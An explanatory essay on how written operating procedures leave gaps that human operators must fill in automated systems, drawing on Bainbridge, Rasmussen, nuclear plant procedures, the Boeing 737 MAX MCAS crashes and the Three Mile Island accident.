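# Standard operating procedures for automated systems and the situations they leave to human operators

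## What automation leaves to the operator, and where written procedures come in

A standard operating procedure (hereafter "procedure") is a written sequence of steps for a stated situation, with a condition that marks when to begin. Power stations, airlines, hospitals and data centres all rely on procedures. In most of these places, machines now do the bulk of routine control, while people watch the machines and step in when something goes wrong. People write procedures in advance, so the steps cover only the situations the writers foresaw. Since the 1960s, engineers and psychologists have studied how situations outside the procedures arise, what operators fall back on when they meet one, and whether years of supervising reliable machinery leave them fit to cope. A popular answer is that operators handle these situations by intuition.

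San Onofre Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in California, had an emergency instruction called *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1982) for use after the reactor shut down or emergency pumps started forcing water into its cooling system. At step 33, the operator checks a tank that collects the discharge from relief valves. Its level should be between 65 and 70 percent, its temperature below 120°F and its pressure below 5 pounds per square inch. If the temperature reads 160°F and every earlier check was normal, the only instruction is to evaluate the cause of the abnormal conditions and go to step 34. Step 34, "Rediagnose Plant Conditions," only sends the operator back to step 22, where the crew starts checking reactor pressure again. Neither step lists a possible cause or a remedy. A foldout page has the crew notify a technical advisor, who may well know the answer from other sources.

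### The parts of a procedure

Rochester Gas and Electric's *Service Water Leak*, a procedure from the Ginna nuclear station in New York State, has all the usual parts in ten pages. Service water cools equipment around the plant. The procedure opens with its entry condition, the event or set of readings on which an operator should start it. Any one of eight symptoms is enough, including a low-pressure alarm, sump pumps running more than usual, a waste tank filling for no known reason, and somebody seeing the leak.

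The steps are set out in two columns. The left column gives the action and the expected response. At step 2, for instance, the operator verifies that at least one pump is running in each of two loops. The right column, headed "Response Not Obtained", gives what to do otherwise. If a pump has tripped, the operator makes sure the other pump in that loop is running. The operator leaves the procedure through "go to" instructions. If three pumps are running and the pressure in either loop is still below 40 pounds per square inch, the operator shuts down the reactor and moves to the reactor-trip procedure. If all goes well, the crew isolates the leak, notifies higher supervision and stops at step 12.

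Expected responses are also useful outside nuclear power. Facilitiesnet, a trade publication for building managers, recommends including a column for them in maintenance procedures, so that staff aren't startled by an alarm that the work itself sets off, and can tell when something else is wrong and back out.

Nebraska Public Power District's *Guideline for Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1984), for the Cooper nuclear station, calls for the right-hand column to give a contingency action for each circumstance in which the expected result might not appear. This is a demanding standard, but it applies to each step separately, so a procedure that meets it may cover a pump that will not start and still miss a combination of readings that nobody thought to connect. The guideline also keeps the reason for an action out of the instruction, with any explanation placed in the right-hand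 column or on the facing page. Short commands are easier to carry out in a hurry, but they can leave an operator who has run out of steps without knowing what the steps were for.

Some gaps in the procedures are deliberate. In the Ginna leak procedure, if water is collecting in the reactor building faster than one sump pump can remove it, the only guidance in the right-hand column is to consider a shutdown and consult the plant staff. If nobody has found the leak by step 9, the crew goes back to step 3, much as at San Onofre. Rochester Gas and Electric also listed "operator discretion" among the entry conditions of Ginna's reactor-trip procedure, apparently because it did not think it had anticipated every good reason to shut down a reactor.

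### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, began *Ironies of Automation* with a designer who thinks the operator unreliable and inefficient and so tries to remove the operator from the system. She held that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble, though she conceded that people with figures on the subject were reluctant to publish them. The designer also still leaves the operator the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an "arbitrary collection", not chosen to suit human abilities, and designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

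Automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, when it fails, to take over or call a more experienced colleague. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and an understanding of the plant to diagnose the fault, and both fade without use. It also requires knowing what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over an automated plant has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

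Experiments on vigilance, going back to Mackworth's in 1950, found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, though Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

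Bainbridge argued that even an operator with perfect attention could not fully check a computer's decisions. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more variables against more exact criteria, so no one can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator has no better standard to judge by, which is why she called the task "impossible".

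The argument is stronger against re-deriving the computer's decision than against checking its effects. Ginna's reactor-trip procedure begins by having the operator confirm that the trip breakers are open, the neutron flux is falling and all the rods are on the bottom. The operator can do this without re-deriving the protection system's decision because a successful shutdown has plain physical signs. In a batch process, where the correct temperature may change from minute to minute, the operator has to know what the right behaviour would be, so Bainbridge's difficulty applies again.

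Bainbridge thought procedures alone were inadequate for handling unfamiliar events, because they "cannot cover all the possibilities". The operator has to monitor the procedure as well as the plant, and fill in whatever is missing. Yet companies train operators to follow instructions and then, in her words, "put them in the system to provide intelligence".

She did not think people could fill every gap left by automation. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to automate it. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The operator's ingenuity matters most when there are minutes to think but no easy way to stop, as in an aircraft in flight.

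Bainbridge's short paper draws on other people's experiments and a few observations. It contains no test of its own, so its standing rests largely on how well its arguments have held up. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016 and used later accidents to illustrate its points. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, also recalled that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge's paper was among those that explained why this would make matters worse.

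### Two remainders

It is easy to run together the work that the automation does not do and the situations that no procedure covers. They overlap only in part:

| | A procedure covers it | No procedure covers it |
|---|---|---|
| **The automation acts** | An automatic reactor shutdown, which the crew then verifies step by step | A controller that compensates for a slow fault, so that no alarm sounds and no entry condition appears |
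| **The automation does not act** | Finding and isolating a service water leak | A relief tank that reads hot after every other check has come out normal |

A non-designed situation is one that neither the automation nor its procedures were written to handle. It belongs at the bottom right, though it may begin at the top right. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the drift it causes, until the drift is beyond control. The operator then takes over a plant that is already in trouble and has no written step for dealing with it.

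The difference between the two kinds of work left to the operator matters to anyone who hopes to reduce the operator's workload by automating more. The work at the bottom left is the natural candidate because it is already written down as conditions and actions. Bainbridge saw little sense in having a person merely carry out a computer's instructions when the computer could drive a more reliable device. Some of that work will stay with people anyway, because automating it is not worth the money or because the public will not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in it. But any of it that is automated is work for which the operator had instructions. The unwritten work at the bottom right stays the same or grows, since new automation can fail in new ways. The operator ends up with less to do, but a larger share of it has no written procedure.

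Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take a broader view of what procedures leave out. They distinguish work-as-imagined, people's assumptions about how a job should be done, from work-as-done, and they class written standards as work-as-imagined. On this view, the gap exists in everyday work as well as in emergencies. As one example, they cite a study by Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams who had to use a new monitor during heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, technicians went through a long routine of plugging in cables, assigning labels and calling up a particular window, because otherwise the team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff had developed this routine themselves, and they came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen.

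### New to whom

The anaesthetic teams had a gap to fill, but by the hundredth operation it can hardly have surprised them. How hard a gap is depends on how new the situation is, and to whom. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, a framework for designing control-room displays, sorted events along these lines:

- Familiar events come up often, and operators have acquired the skills to deal with them.
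- Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them, but the designers foresaw them and built in help such as procedures, decision aids and automatic controllers.
- Unanticipated events are rare and the designers did not foresee them. The operators have to improvise.

Automatic controllers and written procedures both depend on people anticipating events, so they are likely to leave the same events uncovered. If the people who designed the controls didn't think of an event, the people who wrote the emergency procedures probably didn't either, especially if both worked from the same list of accidents.

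The anaesthetic teams fit none of the three classes, since their problem was familiar to them but unforeseen by the designers. Vicente and Rasmussen were concerned with rarer and more dangerous events, and called unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. Earlier reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents similarly attributed the operators' errors to situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. Because these reviews started from cases that ended badly, they provide little evidence of how often operators handled unforeseen events successfully.

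### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) described three levels at which people control what they do. Surfing Complexity's blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) describes this model as still useful. Rasmussen was an engineer who, according to the post, had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits.

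Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, which a person may have learned from experience, worked out beforehand or received from someone else as an instruction or recipe. Following a written procedure is rule-based behaviour. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person has to state the goal explicitly, think through how the system works, form a plan and test it, either by predicting its effects or by trying it out.

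Rasmussen illustrated the levels with one flowmeter. An operator holding the flow at a set point treats the needle as a signal, a quantity to track continuously. The same needle can serve as a sign, which calls up a rule. With the valve open, one position means that all is well and another means that the operator should adjust the flow; with the valve shut, a needle in the wrong place means that the meter needs recalibrating. If the operator recalibrates it and the needle returns to the wrong place, no rule is left to apply. The operator then has to read the needle as a symbol, evidence about what is going on in the pipes, and may begin to suspect a leak.

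A sign serves only to select or modify a rule, so it does not help predict how a plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. People also find it hard to stop reading signs and start reading symbols. As evidence, Rasmussen cited the Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. One operator, Frederick, had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents that the designers had in mind. Another, Faust, described a crew searching several procedures for the one that covered what was happening. "It has not been written, in fact," he said. Rasmussen took this as a case of people unable to give up the search for a rule that did not exist. The testimony describes very well what it is like to run out of procedure, but two witnesses speaking after the event are weak support for a general claim about the mind. Rasmussen acknowledged that it was very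 difficult to study, by experiment or analysis, how well-drilled routines interfere with fresh reasoning.

The three levels cast some doubt on the idea that intuition takes over where procedures stop. Intuition here means a fast judgement that recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones. It draws on experience, so it fits the skill and rule levels better. When a situation is new to everybody, there is little to recognise, and operators have to reason slowly from their understanding of the plant. Rasmussen saw limits there too, because people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once and tend to follow one line of thought without going back to try another. The idea is more plausible in cases like the operating theatre, where the designers had missed something that the staff had met many times.

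### Procedures as automation of people

Guy Boy, a specialist in aerospace systems, writes in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2020) that when engineers know a domain well, they can define what to do and either write it as software or give it to operators as a procedure. He calls the software automation of machines and the procedure "automation of people". Someone who follows a rule without needing to know the reason for it does behave rather like a program. Both software and procedures work inside what he calls a validity space, the range of well-known or expected conditions. Outside it, their rigidity "rapidly leads to instability", and people have to solve problems, for which they need knowledge, know-how and support from their equipment and organisation.

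Boy's most everyday example is a postman whose job is valid for seven hours a day, five days a week, in one neighbourhood. During a strike, the few postmen still at work cover larger areas for longer hours, until they need helpers. They then have to train, supervise and assess those helpers, which was never part of delivering letters. Reading the old instructions more carefully would not have helped, because the job itself changed when they left its validity space.

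This conceptual scheme is based on long experience in aerospace, not on measurements, and "rapidly" is an overstatement. Procedures like Ginna's, which allow "operator discretion" and advise consulting the staff, have some flexibility before they reach their limits. Boy also distinguishes the prescribed task from the activity, or what the operator actually does, so he doesn't suppose that people execute procedures the way a computer executes code.

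His scheme doesn't explain how anyone would know that the plant had moved beyond the situations its procedures cover. An entry condition is supposed to settle whether a procedure applies, but it consists of only a handful of readings, which can match even in a situation the procedure wasn't written for. At Three Mile Island, Frederick had a gauge and a procedure for interpreting it. By then the plant was outside the conditions the procedure's writers had in mind, and he had to find that out from instruments laid out for the accidents they had expected.

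## How procedures are written and why they stay incomplete

Before Three Mile Island, emergency procedures in the American nuclear industry neglected the less severe but more likely emergencies. According to *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants*, a document from Pacific Northwest Laboratories, an official action plan later called for new procedures to cover them. The crew's instructions therefore depended on which accidents someone had chosen to write procedures for.

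Engineers develop most procedures for hazardous work in a similar way. They list the hazards, choose which ones the system must withstand, work out what the operator has to do and how fast, write the steps, test them in a simulator and revise them after accidents. Each stage builds on the previous one, so if engineers leave out an event early, they seldom consider it again until it happens.

### From a list of hazards to a set of steps

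*Intelligent Operating Procedures* (Embrey and Marshall, 2016) describes one way to choose which tasks to analyse in the chemical industry. In a workshop, a team goes through the major-accident scenarios that engineers have already identified and looks for human actions that could start an accident, disable a safeguard or hamper the emergency response. A crane operator might drop something on a pipeline, or a technician might fail to maintain a gas detector. Where no earlier study exists, the team looks for areas with toxic or flammable substances and for maintenance jobs that remove a layer of protection. It then scores the tasks so that the riskiest get the most attention. If an accident is missing from the earlier study and nobody in the workshop thinks of it, it adds no tasks to the analysis.

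Engineers then choose the design basis, the list of events that the system and its procedures must withstand. They often do so with a probability cut-off. Nuclear plants work from a set of analysed events: the US nuclear regulator, NRC (2007), expects a plant's emergency procedures to rest on guidelines drawn from an analysis of accidents and lesser disturbances. For large airliners, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity:

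| Severity | Effect | Permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| **Major** | A significant loss of safety margin, or significantly more work for the crew | Remote: not expected on every aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
| **Hazardous** | A large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries, or so much work that no one can rely on the crew to do it properly | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
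| **Catastrophic** | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type, and never the result of a single failure |

The definition of a failure's severity includes the crew's workload, so a manufacturer has to predict how well pilots will cope with a failure before deciding how rare the failure has to be.

Procedure writers also have to predict how each step could go wrong. In Embrey and Marshall's example, an operator drains a column while a colleague in the control room watches the pressure. The analysts break the job into subtasks and check each step against a list of possible errors, such as omitting the action, doing the right thing to the wrong object, or checking too late. They found that a pressure controller left in manual will not respond if pressure rises in a vessel downstream, so the finished procedure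 has a warning just before the step involving the controller. They also noted that draining normally takes 10 to 15 minutes but could go faster than expected, and that other work might distract the person watching. If any instrument is not reading, the operator must stop and inform the shift engineer. The writers did not try to list every reason an instrument might fail.

Embrey and Marshall complain that many procedures in the oil, gas and chemical industries are long lists of steps with little relation to how people run the plant, often because the writers had little experience of operating it. Operators stop trusting such documents and work out their own methods, which vary from shift to shift. Embrey and Marshall propose that experienced operators agree on how they do the job before anyone writes it down. This seems sensible, but the paper's only evidence is favourable comments from participants.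 It does not compare errors or accidents before and after. Embrey also runs the firm that developed one of the software tools for the method.

Like the short commands in the Cooper guideline, a procedure that matches the job may still give the operator little information about the job's purpose. Ade, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Procedure Performance using Abstraction Hierarchy*, classified 41 steps from three procedures at a training plant that separates oil, gas and water. They judged that 31 steps dealt with physical parts, such as valves, and only 10 with what the system was meant to achieve.

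A trial can expose mistakes in a procedure, but only under the conditions that testers reproduce. For *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where a driverless baggage vehicle stopped during a winter trial because it treated the snow heaped beside the road as an obstacle. A human driver would have gone past. The airport's snow-clearing routine had been good enough for cars but not for the driverless vehicle. The airport also tested a driverless bus on specific routes with only airport staff aboard, although it eventually wants a fleet to carry passengers across the whole airfield. Ten months of driving on one route is useful evidence about the bus, but much weaker evidence of what happens when many buses share the airfield.

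### Counting the combinations

Engineers can usually review single faults one at a time, but combinations of faults quickly become too numerous for this. A plant with 200 components, each of which either works or does not, has 200 possible single faults, 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2) and 1,313,400 triples (200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6). A team that spent ten minutes on each case would finish the single faults in about a week, the pairs in nearly two working years and the triples in about 120. A real plant would have even more cases, since components can fail in several ways and the order of failures may matter.

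But operators need far fewer instructions than there are combinations. A reactor crew may have to shut down for many reasons, but the first checks afterwards are the same. Symptom-based procedures use this overlap by letting operators choose a procedure from plant readings without diagnosing the cause. The instruction to stop draining the column when any instrument is not reading also covers many combinations at once.

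Most combinations are also very rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 200 components has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty on a given day and that the faults are independent. The chance that day is about 2 percent for a single fault, 0.02 percent for a double fault, and 1.3 in a million for a triple fault. Although there are over 6,000 times as many possible triple faults as single faults, the chance of any triple fault occurring is about 15,000 times lower.

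A count of unwritten cases is therefore a poor measure of how incomplete a set of procedures is. It makes more sense to add up the probabilities of the events that the procedures do not cover:

U = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

Here each p is the probability of one event for which no procedure gives an adequate response. If some events would do far more harm than others, each term also needs a weight for the harm.

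This is a good reason to think that procedures can be useful even if the combinations are endless, but it does not show that U is small. The FAA's limits apply to each failure condition separately, and small probabilities add up. If a hundred neglected events each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in ten thousand.

The reply also depends heavily on the assumption that components fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance on a given day that the loss of a shared power supply disables two of the 200 components at once. That is about five times the chance that any of the 19,900 possible pairs will fail that day through independent faults.

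Unnoticed faults are a further difficulty because they remain in place until a second fault occurs. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its existing rules did not stop a manufacturer from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could contribute to a catastrophe when combined with another failure. The new rule depends on the manufacturer identifying pairs of failures that could together cause a catastrophe, where either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. For each pair, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, that the remaining risk is remote once one hidden failure has occurred, and that the probabilities of the hidden failures add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

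### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody can add up the probabilities of events that nobody has thought of, but a log of past events gives an indirect estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(next event is of a new type) ≈ N₁ ÷ N

where N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once and N is the total number of events. To take invented figures, suppose that a plant has logged 1,000 disturbances and that 30 types appear only once. The chance that the next disturbance will be of a type not yet in the log is roughly 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent.

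If we remove each event from the log in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 999, we find 30 events whose type does not. Each of these would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. If the next event comes from the same source, it should have about a 3% chance of being a new type.

The estimate fails when the system changes, because the next event no longer comes from the same source as the recorded ones. A software update can eliminate some faults and create others without adding an entry to the log. Staff may then keep recording familiar disturbances, so N grows and the estimate falls even though the real chance of an unfamiliar one has risen.

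Even in a stable plant, the estimate depends on how finely people sort events into types. If they put every pump fault in one category, they will see few new types. The estimate also does not show how bad a new event would be or whether an existing procedure would cover it. It is most useful for checking a claim that the list of events is complete when many events in the log have happened only once.

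Manufacturers often change familiar aircraft. An airline could have logged every stabiliser fault on the Boeing 737-800 for years without seeing one caused by the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because Boeing added that function for its successor, the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

During development, Boeing found that the MAX's larger engines and their redesigned housings pushed the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted in manual flight with the flaps up, and a high reading of that angle from one sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches.

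Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the company expected pilots to notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column getting heavier, and to trim the aircraft back at once. If the nose-down movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. ThePrint reported that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. Based on these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major," two steps below catastrophic. It told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about crews on all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent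 with FAA guidance.

Boeing tested this in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the extra force on the column and saw signs that the nose was dropping. The engineers did not simulate a cause, such as a false sensor reading, because they were interested in how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. The test therefore left out the other effects that a false reading has in the cockpit.

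On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude on his side differed from those on the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started to push the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

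Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested the full stabiliser movement that MCAS could command. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had assessed it. But AirlineRatings reported that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees of movement possible at low speed, or looked at repeated false activations. Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds during development, and told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept its classification the same.

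The class also determined how much further analysis Boeing did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have led to a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed significant design problems. Boeing's reasoning was circular because it expected crews to cope and so did not carry out the analysis most likely to show that they might not.

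Boeing's assumptions had some basis, since another crew had landed the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before it crashed. But that crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS, according to ThePrint. The NTSB compared their flight with the Lion Air crash and the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The three crews responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

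It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they count on pilots to respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots, and standards for systems that show a crew which action comes first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that there was no method for calculating how likely human error was with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory.

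The Indonesian investigators' list of contributing factors, which Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, includes weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication that instructors had already seen in training. These weaknesses do less to excuse Boeing's assumptions about the crew than they might seem to, because a safety assessment has to hold for the pilots airlines actually employ, including those who have struggled in training. The NTSB did not try to settle whether the crew or Boeing's assumptions were at fault. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB statement that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

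Manufacturers also have to decide whose reactions to test. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a paper drawing on work by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), notes that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing a representative set of pilots. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists among its publications a method for predicting crew errors, from December 2024, and one for choosing test pilots, from December 2025, more than six years after the NTSB's report.

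### Leaving human roles until last

Boeing had a model of the operator, though a poor one. At Schiphol, by contrast, Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues found that the innovation team usually put off designing the human role until it had shown that the technology worked. They interviewed nine members of the department responsible for early work on a programme to make the airfield fully autonomous by 2050. Its projects include driverless buses, baggage robots and autonomous wheelchairs.

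The team first runs a pilot test to show that a machine can do the job on site. It then writes a "concept of operation," which specifies the workers involved, their roles and who is responsible for what during a disruption. One practitioner argued that this order avoids wasting detailed work with many experts if the technology turns out to be unsuitable. This is a fair point at an airport that has dropped many projects after long trials. But another practitioner thought that such questions came up "too late in the game." By the time the team considers the ground staff, it has usually chosen the type of machine and has little room to change it.

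The interviewees disagreed about what should happen when a machine fails. Twenty-six employees had learned to use the autonomous wheelchair and to reset it after a malfunction. One practitioner, however, thought a fallback might be necessary only if the technology was not proven enough. But workers act as safety operators during the pilot tests, so a successful trial shows that the machine works with someone there to step in. This is weak evidence that it will be safe without that person.

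Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues argue that the goal of full automation leaves people with "residual tasks", much as Bainbridge had warned. Their study covers one department at one airport, and they did not interview the workers who end up operating the machines. The first author also spends one or two days a week with the team. The study therefore cannot show how common the practice is, or that it has caused accidents. It does describe a plausible way for the operator's procedure to be written last, when its writers can no longer ask for a different machine.

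### Adding a rule after each accident

Accidents reveal events that procedure writers missed, and organizations usually respond by adding a rule. Each rule may be sensible, but some safety researchers worry that rules added one at a time do not make a good system, especially in abnormal conditions, when people most need clear but flexible guidance.

One reason procedures stay incomplete is that they can compete with each other. The crew of the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed worked through three checklists: for unreliable airspeed, for disagreement between altitude readings and for a runaway stabiliser. Each matched something they could see. The NTSB noted that multiple alerts make it harder to identify which procedure to carry out. The number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of procedures, from 190 pairs with twenty procedures to 780 with forty. Few of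 those pairs will ever matter, for the same reason that few pairs of faults do, but the writer of a new procedure seldom checks it against all the others.

*Increasing reliance on procedural solutions for operational safety*, an entry in a catalogue of aviation hazards from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes airlines enforcing procedures so rigidly that pilots rarely step outside them, and links this to weaker flying skills and a poorer understanding of automation. It also suggests that companies and regulators keep choosing more rules because auditors can check a deviation from a procedure more easily than they can find out how people keep an operation safe. The entry draws partly on the views of one training captain and does not compare strict airlines with lenient ones, so it supports the link between rigid enforcement and weaker skills but does not establish it.

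The same entry reports that deviation from procedure is the top category in accidents caused by crews or operators. Defenders of strict compliance can fairly cite this, but the figure does not show how often crews deviate on flights that end safely. Without that rate, nobody can say how much deviation adds to the risk.

Evidence from the chemical industry has the same weakness. Ade and colleagues cite a review of more than 60 investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, in which about 70 percent of the incidents involved problems with procedures. That figure includes procedures that were badly developed or incomplete as well as procedures that people did not follow. These problems need different remedies, and only failure to follow procedures is an argument for stricter compliance. In the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, operators departed from critical steps, but the procedures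 also gave too little information about the hazards.

The earlier Lion Air flight is a more direct test of what a rule can prevent. The captain set the cutout switches to stop the automatic trim. When he put them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the trim off again and the crew flew on by hand to a safe landing. The remedy in the runaway-stabiliser procedure worked, and the captain had in effect checked it by switching the fault on and off. But the next crew did not learn of this. The maintenance log did not mention the shaking column or the use of that procedure, an omission that the Indonesian investigators listed as a contributing factor.

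On 7 November 2018, after the crash, the FAA ordered an expanded version of the procedure, which described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same kind of fault. After two automatic nose-down movements, they discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer at cutout. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA had specified the right switches, but a crew still had to identify the procedure amid the alerts and then fly an aircraft that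 MCAS had already put out of trim.

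## Four ways a procedure fails to fit the situation

Operators face four kinds of events that no procedure adequately covers, though a count of these events can treat them all alike. A familiar rule may seem to apply but be wrong. Operators may have the right procedure, but it may assume different conditions. It may also depend on instruments that no longer work. Or nobody may have written a procedure at all.

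Each of the four accidents and failures below illustrates one of these forms, though the forms overlap in places. Because all four cases are famous, they are weak evidence of how often each form occurs, but they show how each begins and how long people can take to notice it.

### Three Mile Island: a familiar rule that was wrong

In a pressurised water reactor, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The pressuriser, a tank connected to this circuit, normally holds water with a bubble of steam above it that cushions changes in pressure. If the tank fills with water, or "goes solid," a small change in the volume of water can cause a sharp jump in pressure.

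The operators at Three Mile Island therefore had firm instructions to keep the tank from filling. For the presidential commission on the accident, Eytchison (1979) reviewed the plant's instructions in *Technical Assessment of Operating, Abnormal, and Emergency Procedures*. The pressuriser procedure prohibited a level of 400 inches, a full tank, "at any time except as required for system hydrostatic tests." While the reactor was running, and in the hot condition just after a shutdown, the level had to stay between 45 and 385 inches. The procedure contained no exception for emergencies. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operating licence set the same limits.

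Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. As designed, the automatic systems shut down the turbine and then the reactor, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the crew thought it meant that the valve had closed.

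Coolant kept escaping and the pressure kept falling. After about two minutes, the low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which force water into the reactor circuit. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and towards the open valve. The gauge correctly showed the pressuriser filling, but the reactor as a whole was losing water. The crew had no instrument that measured the water around the core.

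The operators treated the pressuriser level as a sign of how full the whole system was. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, they shut one down and sharply reduced the flow from the other. Nobody closed the backup valve that could isolate the leak until about two hours and twenty minutes into the accident. By then the water had fallen below the top of the core, and roughly half of the core eventually melted.

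Eytchison thought it clear that nobody had meant the rule to put the core at risk to preserve the steam bubble. But he still judged the procedure inadequate, because it might influence operators who saw the level rise after a shutdown, which the procedure did not lead them to expect. He also wrote that operators should act on all the symptoms available to them. These included the falling pressure, which is hard to reconcile with a system that has too much water.

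Eytchison's review of the other procedures suggests that the crew had no sound alternative to the one they chose. The plant had a procedure for loss of coolant, but he judged its section on small leaks misplaced, illogical and impossible to follow. The instructions for a relief valve stuck open were in a different procedure, on pressuriser failures, which had a confusing layout and an incomplete and partly erroneous list of symptoms. The loss-of-coolant procedure also required operators to bypass the automatic safeguards and throttle the emergency pumps however severe the accident was, so even a crew that had correctly diagnosed a leak would have found an instruction to reduce the water supply. The diagnosis would have helped mainly by leading them to close the backup valve.

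Nor did the procedures for the events that started the accident prompt anyone to check the relief valve:

- The turbine-trip procedure recognised that the valve would open, but had no step for making sure that it shut. It also had operators drain coolant as necessary to keep the pressuriser below 240 inches.
- The procedure for losing the feedwater pumps did not mention that the valve would open, although this was very likely.
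- The reactor-trip procedure did not direct anyone to find out why the reactor had tripped.

The pumps that circulated water through the core presented a similar problem. They began to shake as steam mixed with the water, and the crew had shut them all down by about 100 minutes into the accident. The plant's procedure required operators to stop the pumps if vibration passed certain limits, and did not discuss when it might be worth running them anyway. Two other plant documents gave different limits. Eytchison found a general emphasis on avoiding equipment damage and a lack of emphasis on keeping the core cooled.

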